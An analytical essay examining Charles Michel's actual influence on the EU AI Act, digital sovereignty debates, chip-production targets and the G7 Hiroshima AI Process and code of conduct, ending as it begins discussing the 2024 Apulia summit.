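# Charles Michel on the EU AI Act, the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and global AI governance

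## Charles Michel, his office and the EU AI Act

Charles Michel is a Belgian politician who chaired the European Council, the summit of the European Union's heads of state or government, from December 2019 to 30 November 2024. During his term the EU wrote its AI Act, a law that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of artificial intelligence. In May 2023 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies whose summits the EU also attends, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. Michel spoke about AI several times in office and has done so since. It is hard to say whether this makes him an advocate of global AI governance, because EU leaders adopt many texts jointly and most of the work on the AI Act took place in bodies he did not run.

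### Career and later statements on AI

Charles Michel's father, Louis Michel, was Belgium's foreign minister and later an EU commissioner. Charles won a seat on a provincial council at 18. In October 2014, aged 38, he became the youngest Belgian prime minister since 1841, according to *After power, after Europe*, a 2026 interview in The Brussels Times. His coalition collapsed in late 2018 in a dispute over migration. EU leaders chose him the following summer to chair the European Council, and he held the post until António Costa, a former Portuguese prime minister, succeeded him on 1 December 2024. Michel now runs a consultancy in Brussels and holds academic posts at the College of Europe and at the China Europe International Business School (CEIBS), which the EU and the Chinese government founded in 1994.

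Michel's public statements on AI since leaving office include two speeches at CEIBS events in 2026. On 8 May he addressed a forum in Beijing by video. CEIBS's *Charting the next chapter of China–EU business in the age of AI* (2026) quotes him calling the changes AI brings "not reasons to slow down, but reasons to govern better". He wanted the EU and China to listen to each other, respect their differences, aim at tangible results and move at the right speed. He did not ask them to adopt the same rules, and said both should remain able to diverge where they had to.

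Michel's second speech, in Brussels on 24 June, was more about power. CEIBS's *Shaping the future* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is about sovereignty, leadership, security, and increasingly, power". It also reports the difficulties he listed, which were the contest over chips and raw materials, the cost of data centres and energy, and the balance between innovation and accountability. He called for "responsible collaboration". *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, adds that he asked for "multilateral and bilateral frameworks" in which the EU and China could reduce risks and manage their competition.

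In both speeches he argued for governance across political blocs. But he held no office by then, and his audience was from an institution where he has a post. The published accounts come from that institution and a state newspaper, and they record no proposal for a specific rule, treaty or agency.

### Who can do what to an EU law

The Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Artificial intelligence* notes in its review of EU policy that only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since December 2019. A proposal goes to the European Parliament and to the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the national governments. Parliament and Council each amend the text, and it becomes law only if both agree on one version.

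The European Council is a different body from the Council of the EU. Its members are the national leaders, its own president and the president of the Commission. Under Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union, it sets the Union's general political direction and priorities and has no legislative function. After a summit, the leaders issue "conclusions", an agreed text in which they can invite the Commission to make a proposal or press the ministers in the Council of the EU to act faster, but they cannot use it to amend a bill.

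The leaders in the European Council do not vote on bills, but they have some influence over them. They head the governments whose ministers do vote, and the president of the Commission attends when they agree their conclusions. The president of the European Council has no vote, but he can influence the conclusions because he writes the first draft, in cooperation with the president of the Commission and the leader whose country holds the rotating presidency of the Council.

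People often confuse the European Council with the Council of the EU. Brussels Signal (2024), for example, opened its report on the vote of 21 May 2024 by saying that the "European Council" had unanimously approved the AI Act, when ministers in the Council of the EU had approved it. The same article even reproduces a post by Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, about his meeting that day with the EU's digital ministers.

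The surname adds to the confusion, because a reader who sees "European Council", "Michel" and "AI Act" in one news story could very easily mix up Charles Michel and his brother Mathieu, and their jobs. Belgium held the rotating presidency in the first half of 2024, so Mathieu Michel made the statement welcoming the vote, in which he praised the Act's emphasis on trust, transparency and accountability. He had been Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation since October 2020, according to *Mathieu Michel*, a profile by the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor. The Belgian public broadcaster VRT NWS mentioned that the two men are brothers in *Federal Secretary of State tests positive for coronavirus*.

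### The AI Act and its makers

The Act classifies uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans some outright, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people's behaviour, and partly bans predictive policing based on profiling. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device, may enter the EU market only if their makers meet strict requirements, such as those on testing, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots are subject to lighter transparency rules, which require that people can tell they are dealing with a machine. Most other software carries no new obligations.

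The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models that can serve as the base for many products. Their developers must document how a model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a possible "systemic risk", must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. An AI Office inside the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

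The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* of the Act covers all the steps below except the two Parliament votes and the Commission's 2025 proposal, which are on the public record.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 October 2020 | Request for a definition of high-risk AI | European Council (leaders) |
| 21 April 2021 | Proposal for the AI Act | Commission |
| 6 December 2022 | Negotiating position | Council of the EU (ministers) |
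| 14 June 2023 | Negotiating position | Parliament |
| 9 December 2023 | Provisional deal after three days of talks | Council of the EU and Parliament |
| 13 March 2024 | Approval | Parliament |
| 21 May 2024 | Final approval; in force from 1 August | Council of the EU |
| 19 November 2025 | Proposal to simplify the Act | Commission |
| 7 May 2026 | Provisional deal on the simplification | Council of the EU and Parliament |
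| 29 June 2026 | Final approval of the simplification | Council of the EU |

The leaders appear once, six months before there was any bill to discuss.

The 2026 amendment mostly delays the Act's rules. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Lawmakers also limited the overlap between the Act and older laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. But they banned AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They also gave providers until 2 December 2026 to put transparency measures for AI-generated content in place, a shorter grace period than first proposed.

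The Act has been law since August 2024 and its prohibitions already apply, but under the amended timetable its core rules, those for high-risk systems, will not apply for at least another year. These rules are the only part of the Act on which the leaders had made a specific request.

### What the leaders asked for under Michel

EU leaders held a special summit on 1 and 2 October 2020. Nearly half of their conclusions concerned the single market, industry and digital policy, and most of the rest concerned foreign affairs, especially relations with Turkey and China. One of the thirty paragraphs dealt specifically with AI. In it, the leaders stated that the EU needs to be a "global leader" in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. They invited the Commission to find ways to increase investment in AI, improve links between European research centres, and provide a "clear, objective definition of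 high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems" (European Council, 2020).

The last request matters because the expensive obligations in the later Act depend on that definition. Companies in the high-risk category have to test, document and monitor, which companies outside it mostly do not have to do. Asking for a clear and objective definition was therefore at least as much a request for predictability for business as a request for protection. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 had already proposed confining the heaviest rules to high-risk uses, and the leaders adopted that category and asked for it to be defined more clearly.

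The Act lists sensitive areas, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and adds AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The list is fairly clear, but it is less objective than it might have been, because a provider whose system falls in a listed area may still judge that it poses no significant risk and treat it as exempt. In 2026 lawmakers restored a duty to register such self-exempted systems in an EU database, after the simplification proposal had dropped it.

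Michel's best-known remarks on the bill early in its passage through Parliament and Council came in his keynote at the Tallinn Digital Summit in Estonia on 7 September 2021. The speech, *EU's Digital Revolution*, named the Artificial Intelligence Act once, fourth in a list of five digital bills, between the Digital Markets Act and a bill on electronic identity. Michel correctly said that all five were with "legislators, Council, and Parliament" and promised that EU leaders would give them "fresh impetus" in October. He did not discuss the AI bill's contents, though he did say that transparency should extend to how organisations deploy algorithms, in a passage that also covered taxes and finance. Most of the speech concerned partnerships, cybersecurity and his argument that Europe should depend less on others. Mangin's report for the news service Agence Europe, *Charles Michel and Valdis Dombrovskis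 highlight EU's digital priorities in Tallinn*, gave the speech the same emphasis and mentioned the AI Act as one item on the October agenda.

October's impetus turned out to be slight. The leaders met on the 21st and 22nd with energy prices, migration and a legal dispute with Poland ahead of them, and Angela Merkel was attending what looked like her last summit as German chancellor. They reached the digital agenda on the Friday afternoon, shortly before the end, and spent about ten minutes on it, as Table.Media's *Apéro* (2021) worked out from the tweets of Michel's own spokesman. (Leaders now give the subject more room. They debated the benefits and dangers of AI at a summit in Dublin in November 2026, Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reported, two years after Michel had left.)

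The written result was a single list item in the European Council's conclusions (2021). In it, the leaders called for rapid progress on an "innovation-friendly regulatory framework for artificial intelligence". The framework's stated purpose was to speed up the uptake of AI by companies and public bodies, on the condition that safety and fundamental rights were respected.

Council of the European Union's *European Council meeting (21 and 22 October 2021)* (2021) contains the draft that Michel prepared and circulated to governments on 11 October, which shows a little of his own contribution. The draft already included the item on AI, with the same purpose and conditions, but not the words "innovation-friendly", which gave the leaders' message its slant. Those words were added over the next eleven days. The item on data changed in the same way. The draft referred to a "comprehensive regulatory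 framework", and the final version adds that it should be conducive to innovation. Neither text identifies who asked for the additions, but some governments very likely worried that the EU was about to regulate too heavily and wanted that concern on paper.

In June 2024, after the AI Act had passed, EU leaders adopted a Strategic Agenda, the list of priorities they agree every five years to guide the other institutions. European Sources Online's *Strategic Agenda 2024-2029* (2024) describes it as a collective effort led by the European Council's president, so Michel had more to do with this text than with most. The European Council's *Strategic Agenda 2024* (2024) mentions AI once, listing it after defence and space among the technologies in which Europe should build up its own capacity. It does not name the AI Act, and its opening passage on the Union's achievements since 2019 mentions only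 an "ambitious framework for the digital transition". The leaders also promised to cut the regulatory burden on business "at all levels". The 2026 simplification of the Act fits that promise well, though the Commission proposed it a year after Michel's term had ended.

The European Council adopted the agenda on 27 June 2024, five weeks after the ministers' final vote on the Act. In *Remarks by President Charles Michel following the European Council meeting*, Michel (2024) went through the new priorities for the press: democratic values, competitiveness and defence. He singled out the migration pact as a success of the past months and thanked the Belgian presidency for its work in closing legislative files with the Parliament, but did not mention AI.

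### How much the leaders shaped the law

There is a reasonable case that the European Council steered the Act. The leaders asked for a definition of high-risk AI, and half a year later the Commission produced a bill centred on that definition. The preamble attributes the aim of global leadership in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI to the European Council, and a footnote cites page 6 of the October 2020 conclusions, which contains the paragraph on AI. An unofficial annotated copy of the Act reproduces the footnote under *Recital (5)*. The ministers' negotiating position of December 2022 was also in line with the 2021 message, as it narrowed the high-risk category to leave out systems unlikely to cause serious harm.

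Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI in July 2019, before she or Michel took office, and the white paper had set out a high-risk category eight months before the leaders asked for one. Agence Europe reported that the October 2020 conclusions had "barely changed" from earlier drafts by the time the leaders adopted them, which suggests that officials had already settled the wording, knowing the Commission's plans. The footnote is weak evidence because preambles to EU laws routinely cite political endorsements, and this one also credits the Parliament, which adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI and robotics on 20 October 2020. Ministers who wanted a narrower law in 2022 hardly needed a ten-minute summit discussion to persuade them, since they and the leaders answered to the same national interests.

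Among AI developers, the Act is now best known for its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include them, and the European Council's conclusions of 2020 and 2021 do not mention the subject. Ministers and members of Parliament added the rules during the negotiations. National leaders influenced that phase as heads of their own governments. According to Brussels Signal, France and Germany opposed parts of the deal for fear of losing ground to competitors, until the Commission persuaded them. The dispute was between national governments, the ministers' Council and the Commission, and no one used the European Council's conclusions to settle it.

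The Act would probably have looked much the same without the two sets of conclusions. They gave the Commission political cover and may have sped up the process somewhat. This judgment would need revisiting if the Commission's drafters testified that the October 2020 request changed their definition.

The claim is weaker still for Michel personally, and he does not seem to make it himself. He has a high view of the job he held, and complained to The Brussels Times in 2026 that some people would like to reduce the president to someone who sends leaders their invitations. In that interview he claimed credit for the joint purchase of vaccines, for Ukraine's status as a candidate for membership and for seeing early that Europe would have to rely less on Washington. He had picked out the pandemic recovery fund and the support for Ukraine as his term ended, in The Brussels Times' *Europe 'must not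 become the world's museum', warns Charles Michel* (2024). The AI Act comes up in neither interview. The interviewers' questions may explain part of that, but Michel readily said he had been right on the other subjects.

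## Digital sovereignty and the case for a European model of AI

Michel's main argument about AI is part of a broader argument about technology, which he made in three speeches before the Commission proposed the AI Act. He gave *Strategic autonomy for Europe* on 28 September 2020 at Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, and did not mention AI. The same week he gave *The Digital in a fractious world* at a forum of the Financial Times and ETNO, which represents Europe's telecoms operators. On 3 February 2021 he gave *Digital sovereignty is central to European strategic autonomy* at Masters of Digital, an event run by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The last two speeches each included only a few sentences about AI.

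The argument is roughly that Europe relies too heavily on others for its technology, which leaves it exposed. On this view, Europe can offer an alternative to the American and Chinese ways of running a digital economy, and its market is large enough to spread that alternative abroad. Strict rules will help its companies, because customers will prefer technology they can trust. But the rules will not be enough if Europe lacks chips, data storage and networks of its own.

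### Autonomy in an open market

At Masters of Digital, Michel defined strategic autonomy as "being able to make choices", which for the EU meant reducing its dependence on others so that it could better defend its interests and values. Digital sovereignty was the technological part of this. He said there could be no strategic autonomy without it, but he did not define it more precisely. In *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) examined 180 EU web pages that used the term in the year to March 2021 and found that the institutions used it inconsistently, sometimes for something the EU already had and sometimes for a goal.

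Michel was clearer about what he did not mean by digital sovereignty. He rejected protectionism, saying that trade benefited Europe and that foreign companies would always be welcome. He also rejected self-sufficiency, calling it "neither desirable nor realistic" to produce everything at home. He considered some dependence on others natural, even desirable, and objected only to too much of it. In Berlin that November, he said in *State of Europe* (2021) that too much dependence was a problem "even on our best friends". By then, EU leaders had jointly called for more digital sovereignty in an open manner, as Wahl (2021) reported in *EU Leaders Give Guidance on EU's Digital Transformation*.

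Michel gave no test for when dependence becomes excessive, so a government could defend almost any subsidy or preference for local firms as strategic autonomy. At Bruegel he gave a fairly safe example, that countries complying less with European standards would get less access to the European market. European firms have to meet those standards too, so this is not protectionism in the usual sense. A harder case came in June 2026, when the Commission proposed a second law to support the chip industry. In *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the Commission describes its aims much as Michel did, as choosing one's own path and reducing excessive dependence while staying open. But Global Trade Alert (2026), which monitors trade measures, rates all three measures it lists from the proposal, including an incentive to use local content, as "likely harmful" to trade.

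Michel cited the pandemic, when Europe ran short of face masks and chips, as evidence that dependence was dangerous. With chips scarce, German car production fell to its 1975 level, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). The case for new factories is stronger now than in 2020, when one could reasonably object that the shortage was worldwide rather than pressure from a supplier, and that larger stocks or a wider range of suppliers would have been cheaper. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. In 2026 Science Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes* reported a threat of American limits on exports of AI chips and models. Stocks and other suppliers would still help against such a cut-off, but there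 are very few alternatives for the most advanced AI chips.

### Between the American and Chinese models

At the FT-ETNO forum, Michel described an American model of "business above all" and a Chinese model of authoritarian state control, and said there was plenty of room between them for a human-centred model. In February 2021, two weeks after Joe Biden became US president, Michel spoke only of an "unregulated model" and a "state-controlled model", without linking either to a country. In the same speech, he proposed a joint technology agenda with the United States, but still named China as a state that used data to control its citizens.

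Michel's contrast is too neat. California's privacy law took effect in January 2020, and Michel himself saw a consensus forming on both sides of the Atlantic that large technology companies could threaten democratic values. He could reply that he was describing tendencies, and the United States did lack a general federal privacy law. But even if there is room for a third model, other countries may not adopt it and customers may not pay for it.

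Michel's most specific remark about AI concerned insurance. He thought it reasonable to use health data for research, but "not acceptable" for insurers to use AI and people's data to select clients and optimise profits. Insurers would object that they have always sorted customers by risk, and that if they could not, low-risk customers would pay too much and drop their cover. But with enough personal data, an insurer can sort people so finely that those most likely to need cover cannot afford it, which defeats much of the purpose of insurance.

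The AI Act lets insurers use AI to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but classifies these uses as high-risk. Insurers must therefore meet the requirements for high-risk AI. The 2026 changes delayed those requirements. The high-risk category does not cover car and home insurance. Lawmakers thus allowed, under conditions, something close to what Michel had said was unacceptable.

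### Spreading rules through the market

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread without any treaty. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow its rules, and if making two versions of a product costs more than making one, it applies the European standard everywhere. Michel praised her book at Bruegel and said Europeans had become a world power without realising it, like the Molière character who finds that he has been speaking prose. His examples of the effect included the EU's chemicals rules, which he said make toys safer around the world, and its data protection law, the GDPR.

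The effect depends on the cost of making a separate version. A toymaker may not want two production lines, but an AI company can fairly easily release a product later in Europe, or without some of its features. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles both images and text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Rules on how developers train a model should have more influence outside Europe than rules on how people use it, since few developers would want to train a large model twice.

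Michel also expected European values to spread along with the rules. China's 2021 personal data law is a counterexample, because it borrowed a good deal from the GDPR but left the state with wide access to data.

Still, Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, described the effects of the EU's digital rules outside Europe as extensive. It noted that US senator Elizabeth Warren, on a visit to the European Parliament in October 2023, had asked how the Parliament had managed to tame Big Tech.

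At the FT-ETNO forum, Michel also described leading in the technology itself as a way to set standards. His example was GSM, the European mobile phone standard that much of the world adopted. GSM had strong European manufacturers behind it, including Nokia and Ericsson, so it is a better argument for building an industry than for relying on market size. Europe has no AI companies of comparable strength.

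### Data as a natural resource

Michel explained the need for limits on the use of data by comparing it with natural resources. He did so at Masters of Digital and again on 22 February 2021, in a speech to members of the European and national parliaments that he included in his collection *The European way* (2021). Countries had grown rich by exploiting nature to excess, and had come to see that they could not go on doing so. With the growth of AI and supercomputers, data would become the most important resource of the century, and Europe should not make the same mistake with it. Companies had already abused personal data for profit, and states for control. The "environment" in need of protection was democracy and individual freedom. (He returned to the comparison at the UN in 2024.)

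The comparison works best in showing who is harmed. A factory that pollutes a river keeps its profits while people downstream suffer the damage. Likewise, a company gains from collecting personal data while others are harmed by leaks or manipulation. Some of them never agreed to the collection, because data about one person often reveals something about relatives or colleagues. Individuals cannot solve this by being careful, which is a sound reason to have rules. Michel also argued that citizens would not tolerate abuse for ever, so a company that wants to keep receiving their data should protect their trust. He offered no evidence for this prediction.

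The comparison works badly for scarcity because data, unlike oil, is not used up when a company copies or reuses it. The usual remedy for overexploitation, taking less, therefore does not carry over. Michel did not want it to, and told the FT-ETNO audience that Europe needed to "fully exploit the potential of data". He objected to the purpose of some uses and the lack of respect for people's freedoms. Misusing a medical record wrongs a particular person and does not deplete a common stock, which is why the GDPR gives rights to individuals and sets no quotas. So the comparison supports having rules on data but is little help in choosing them.

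### Whether trustworthy AI sells

Michel told the telecoms companies that "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI would give European businesses a competitive edge worldwide. He expected the same of secure cloud storage, for which he imagined a "Stored in Europe" brand. The idea is plausible for customers such as hospitals and banks, which have a lot to lose from a careless supplier.

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, took nearly the opposite view in September 2024. Von der Leyen had commissioned a report from him on European competitiveness. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying of the GDPR and the AI Act that "we are killing our companies". He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

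Draghi's criticism may be fair as a warning, but it does not explain how Europe fell behind. The AI Act had come into force only the month before his report. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but he traces the problem to the earlier rise of the internet, whose productivity gains Europe largely missed, according to The Next Web's *EU must close innovation gap to overcome 'existential challenge', warns Draghi* (2024). In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) name the lack of European capital as the main cause of the gap in frontier AI. Draghi also wanted far more investment, €750–800 billion a year, according to HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*.

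Michel also predicted that the rules would bring an advantage, but there is little sign of one. The largest American cloud companies hold nearly 70% of the European market, according to the World Economic Forum's *The AI race is becoming a race to power* (2026). "Stored in Europe" has not won over most European customers, who should have found it most appealing. If European providers do gain market share, it may be because buyers fear that Washington could cut them off, in which case the provider's location would matter more to them than its ethics.

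The figures for AI itself are worse. *The AI race*, a Euronews article (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026), lists 40 foundation models (roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models) for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe. It presents these as totals, but they match Stanford University's count of notable models from 2024 alone, so Europe has certainly produced more than three. The gap is still very large, and it is similar for compute, the processing power that AI needs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, while Germany and France had marginal shares.

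Part of the explanation is that AI did not develop as Michel expected. In February 2021 he thought Europe would be in a much better position than before because of its industrial data and the move to edge computing, which processes data close to the device. Developers of the leading models instead came to rely on huge data centres full of specialised chips, which favoured the American companies that could pay for them. Few politicians foresaw this in early 2021. Industrial data may still give Europe an advantage, and Draghi also advised the EU to concentrate on AI for sectors such as manufacturing and robotics, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Draghi's blueprint*.

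AI World lists 101 publicly known AI computing projects in Europe, though the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which is part of a scenario, projects that Europe will have around 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031. This capacity will also need customers, and the think tank interface argues that the EU's planned "gigafactories" for AI can succeed only if their planners take demand into account from the start. American clusters often have a leading AI company as their main customer, and Europe has few such companies.

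### From 10% to 20% of the world's chips

Michel said in both his FT-ETNO and Masters of Digital speeches that Europe accounted for 10% of global chip production and should double its share. In March 2021 the Commission set an official target of 20% by 2030, but for the most advanced and energy-efficient chips, whereas Michel had spoken of chip production in general.

The Commission's starting figure of 10% was wrong for that purpose. The European Court of Auditors found that it referred to the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, across the whole chip business. In 2020 only two companies, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, made chips at 5 nanometres, then the most advanced size, and the EU could make nothing below 22 nanometres. Europe's share of advanced chips was close to zero, rather than halfway to the target as the figures implied.

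The EU had tried something similar before. A 2013 strategy aimed to reverse the decline in its share, and European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster. The auditors estimated that the EU would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to reach 20% by 2030. Its share of the market by value was 9.9% in 2019 and 9.8% in 2022, and is forecast to reach 11.7% in 2030, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025).

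Nothing since then suggests that the target is within reach. Intel scrapped a planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany. The trade journalist van Gerven (2026) called the goal "far too ambitious" in *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*. Science Business reported that Pierre Chastanet, the Commission official in charge of the chip industry, told a conference in June 2026 that the EU had maintained its share while the world market doubled. This was an improvement, since the share had been falling for two decades, but Michel and the Commission had asked for more. In October 2026, European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) still put the EU at less than 10% of global production.

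If anything, Europe's weakness in chips supports Michel's view that rules need an industry behind them. But the target, a share of world production, is a poor measure of the security he wanted. The auditors noted that the pandemic shortages in Europe were mostly not of cutting-edge chips, and that most of the demand was for much older types. AI needs the newest ones. Chastanet said that a data centre needs processors, AI accelerators and memory, and that Europe's capacity to design and make these is very limited. The Commission's 2026 proposal includes a plant for leading-edge chips, which might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

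In the chip industry, Europe is strongest in equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that every manufacturer of the most advanced chips uses, so the countries Europe depends on for those chips also depend on Europe. This fits Michel's idea of managing interdependence better than the 20% target does, though he did not mention ASML in any of the three speeches.

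## The EU at the G7 summits in Hiroshima and Apulia

Michel attended two G7 summits that produced joint texts on AI, in Hiroshima in May 2023 and in the Italian region of Apulia in June 2024. The EU can spread its rules through its market without other countries' agreement, but at the G7 it has to negotiate with members such as the United States and Japan, neither of which has a law comparable to the AI Act.

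### Why the EU sends two presidents

The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part in all their working sessions but never holds the rotating presidency, and the European Business Review calls it a "non-enumerated" member. The Global Donor Platform for Rural Development, a network of aid donors, calls it a guest. Hiroshima Prefecture's *G7 Hiroshima Summit Commemorative Gallery* lists Michel and von der Leyen under "G7", separately from the invited leaders. The label makes little practical difference because the EU joins in the G7's texts whether it is called a member or a guest.

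The first summit, at Rambouillet near Paris in 1975, did not include the European Community, the EU's forerunner. According to *G7 Governance*, a study on the University of Toronto's G7 site, Luxembourg's prime minister, Gaston Thorn, thought the real issue was whether the Community would take part or only some of its members, acting for themselves. The Community also had a legal argument, because its founding treaty gave the Commission the sole right to speak for the members on certain economic matters. The eventual compromise was to send the presidents of both the Commission and the Council. The historian Giuliano Garavini dates their first appearance to the 1977 London summit.

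Since 2009 the EU's second seat has belonged to the permanent president of the European Council. Under the EU treaties, he represents the Union abroad in foreign and security policy, while the Commission represents it in most other fields, including technology regulation. Von der Leyen, as Commission president, was therefore the obvious person to speak for the EU when AI came up at a G7 summit. Michel's silence on AI is weaker evidence of indifference than a national leader's would be, because a national leader has to cover every subject.

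A G7 communiqué is a political promise made in the name of all the leaders. Parliaments do not ratify it, courts do not enforce it, and Michel and von der Leyen could not use it to oblige the European Parliament or the ministers to vote a particular way. Some outside researchers monitor compliance. Shortly before the Hiroshima summit, John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, put compliance with the previous year's priority commitments at over 90% in *G7 Japan*, The Global Governance Project's magazine for the summit. High scores may partly reflect soft wording, since a government can hardly fail to keep a promise to "advance discussions".

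Officials known as sherpas negotiate G7 communiqués for months before each summit. A sentence in a communiqué shows what Michel was willing to accept, but not who proposed it or whether he cared about it. The Council's website publishes the opening of the Hiroshima communiqué among the European Council's own statements and speeches. Anyone searching the site for Michel's views on AI could easily mistake the G7 leaders' promise to advance discussions on "inclusive artificial intelligence (AI) governance" for a statement of his own.

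### What the leaders agreed in Hiroshima

The Hiroshima summit ran from 19 to 21 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. In their communiqué, the G7 leaders dealt with AI mainly in one long paragraph that also covers quantum technology and the metaverse. They began by conceding that international governance had "not necessarily kept pace" with new digital technologies.

On AI, they stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", which would let a company reuse much of its work on one country's rules to satisfy another's. They shared the goal of trustworthy AI but recognised that "approaches and policy instruments" might vary among them. This left room for both the detailed law the EU was writing and the looser guidance Japan and the United States preferred.

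The leaders also encouraged the development and adoption of international technical standards, which can specify, for example, how to test a system or document its training. This was the main point of the Reuters report *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (Komiya and Mukherjee, 2023). The communiqué adds that standards work should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Only the EU was close to having a comprehensive binding framework, so this phrase very likely protected the AI Act from standards that might undercut it.

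The G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group that would discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The group was to work with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. The suggested topics were governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

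This mandate was for discussions and did not mention a code of conduct for companies. According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct*, that idea dates from 31 May, ten days after the summit, when the Commission announced at a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council that it intended to work on a code. It then developed the text with its G7 partners. On the EU side, most of the credit for the code therefore belongs to the Commission.

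### Who spoke about AI in Hiroshima

Von der Leyen made the best-known EU remarks on AI at the summit. At the first session, on 19 May, she told the other leaders that "we need to agree to guardrails" for developing AI in the EU, in line with democratic values. She wanted AI systems to be "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory, regardless of their origin". The Commission issued the remarks under her name, and they appear in Insight EU Monitoring's *Quotes from President von der Leyen at the first session* (2023). Reuters also quoted her, but not Michel.

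Michel drew attention for subjects other than AI. At his briefing in Hiroshima, he said the EU wanted to reduce its over-dependence on China and urged Beijing to press Russia to end its war, the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder reported. Belga News Agency's *EU confirms restrictions on trade in Russian diamonds* covers his announcement of a new sanction. When he met Justin Trudeau, they discussed Haiti and the peace talks between Armenia and Azerbaijan, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's office. None of these accounts mentions him speaking about AI, but reporters and press offices are selective, so he may have done so.

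Von der Leyen left AI out of her preview of the Hiroshima summit. *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference*, which she gave with Michel before they travelled, covered Ukraine, China, economic security, clean technology and infrastructure. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, did discuss AI at length in Hiroshima. According to the Italian Government's *President Meloni's press conference at the G7 Summit*, she feared that AI would replace human abilities rather than improve them, and so increase inequality and weaken democracies.

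Michel's essay for the summit magazine is better evidence of his priorities, since he was free to choose his subjects. In "Stronger together for the common good", he argued against deglobalisation and for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. He did not mention AI, but in the one paragraph on digital technology he wrote that people must be able to trust it, which required safe data and robust safeguards for fundamental freedoms.

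Writing about trade and poverty, Michel warns in the essay against "a global hodgepodge of different norms, standards and trading practices". The warning could also serve as an argument for common rules on AI, but it goes further than the communiqué, in which the leaders accepted that their rules would differ and tried to make them compatible.

### The principles and the code

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. They called on developers to commit to the code and promised to review both documents as the technology changed. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) names von der Leyen among the leaders who subscribed to the statement. The press release also says that the principles and the voluntary code complement the binding AI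 Act at international level.

The code restates the eleven principles as actions and adds detail. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release. Developers should combine their own tests with independent ones, such as having people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The code lists dangers to look for, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, or models that copy themselves.

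The AI Act makes similar demands on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. But it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, whereas the code leaves "advanced" undefined. A company that neglects the code risks embarrassment at most, while under the Act the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

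The code and the Act differ just as much on incidents. Under the code, developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents to one another, governments, researchers and civil society. It sets no deadline and does not say which authority a developer should notify of a particular incident. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An official can check whether a developer has done so, which is harder under the code because almost any company can say it is working towards sharing information.

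The two texts are much closer on labelling AI-generated content. The code calls for watermarks or similar techniques where technically feasible, and the Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, also as far as technically feasible. The main difference is that the code cannot be enforced.

### Apulia

AI was more prominent at the next summit, held from 13 to 15 June 2024. Meloni, now the host, had made it one of her themes and invited Pope Francis to address the leaders about it. One of the six working sessions covered AI and energy along with Africa and the Mediterranean (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). On 14 June the leaders adopted a 36-page communiqué.

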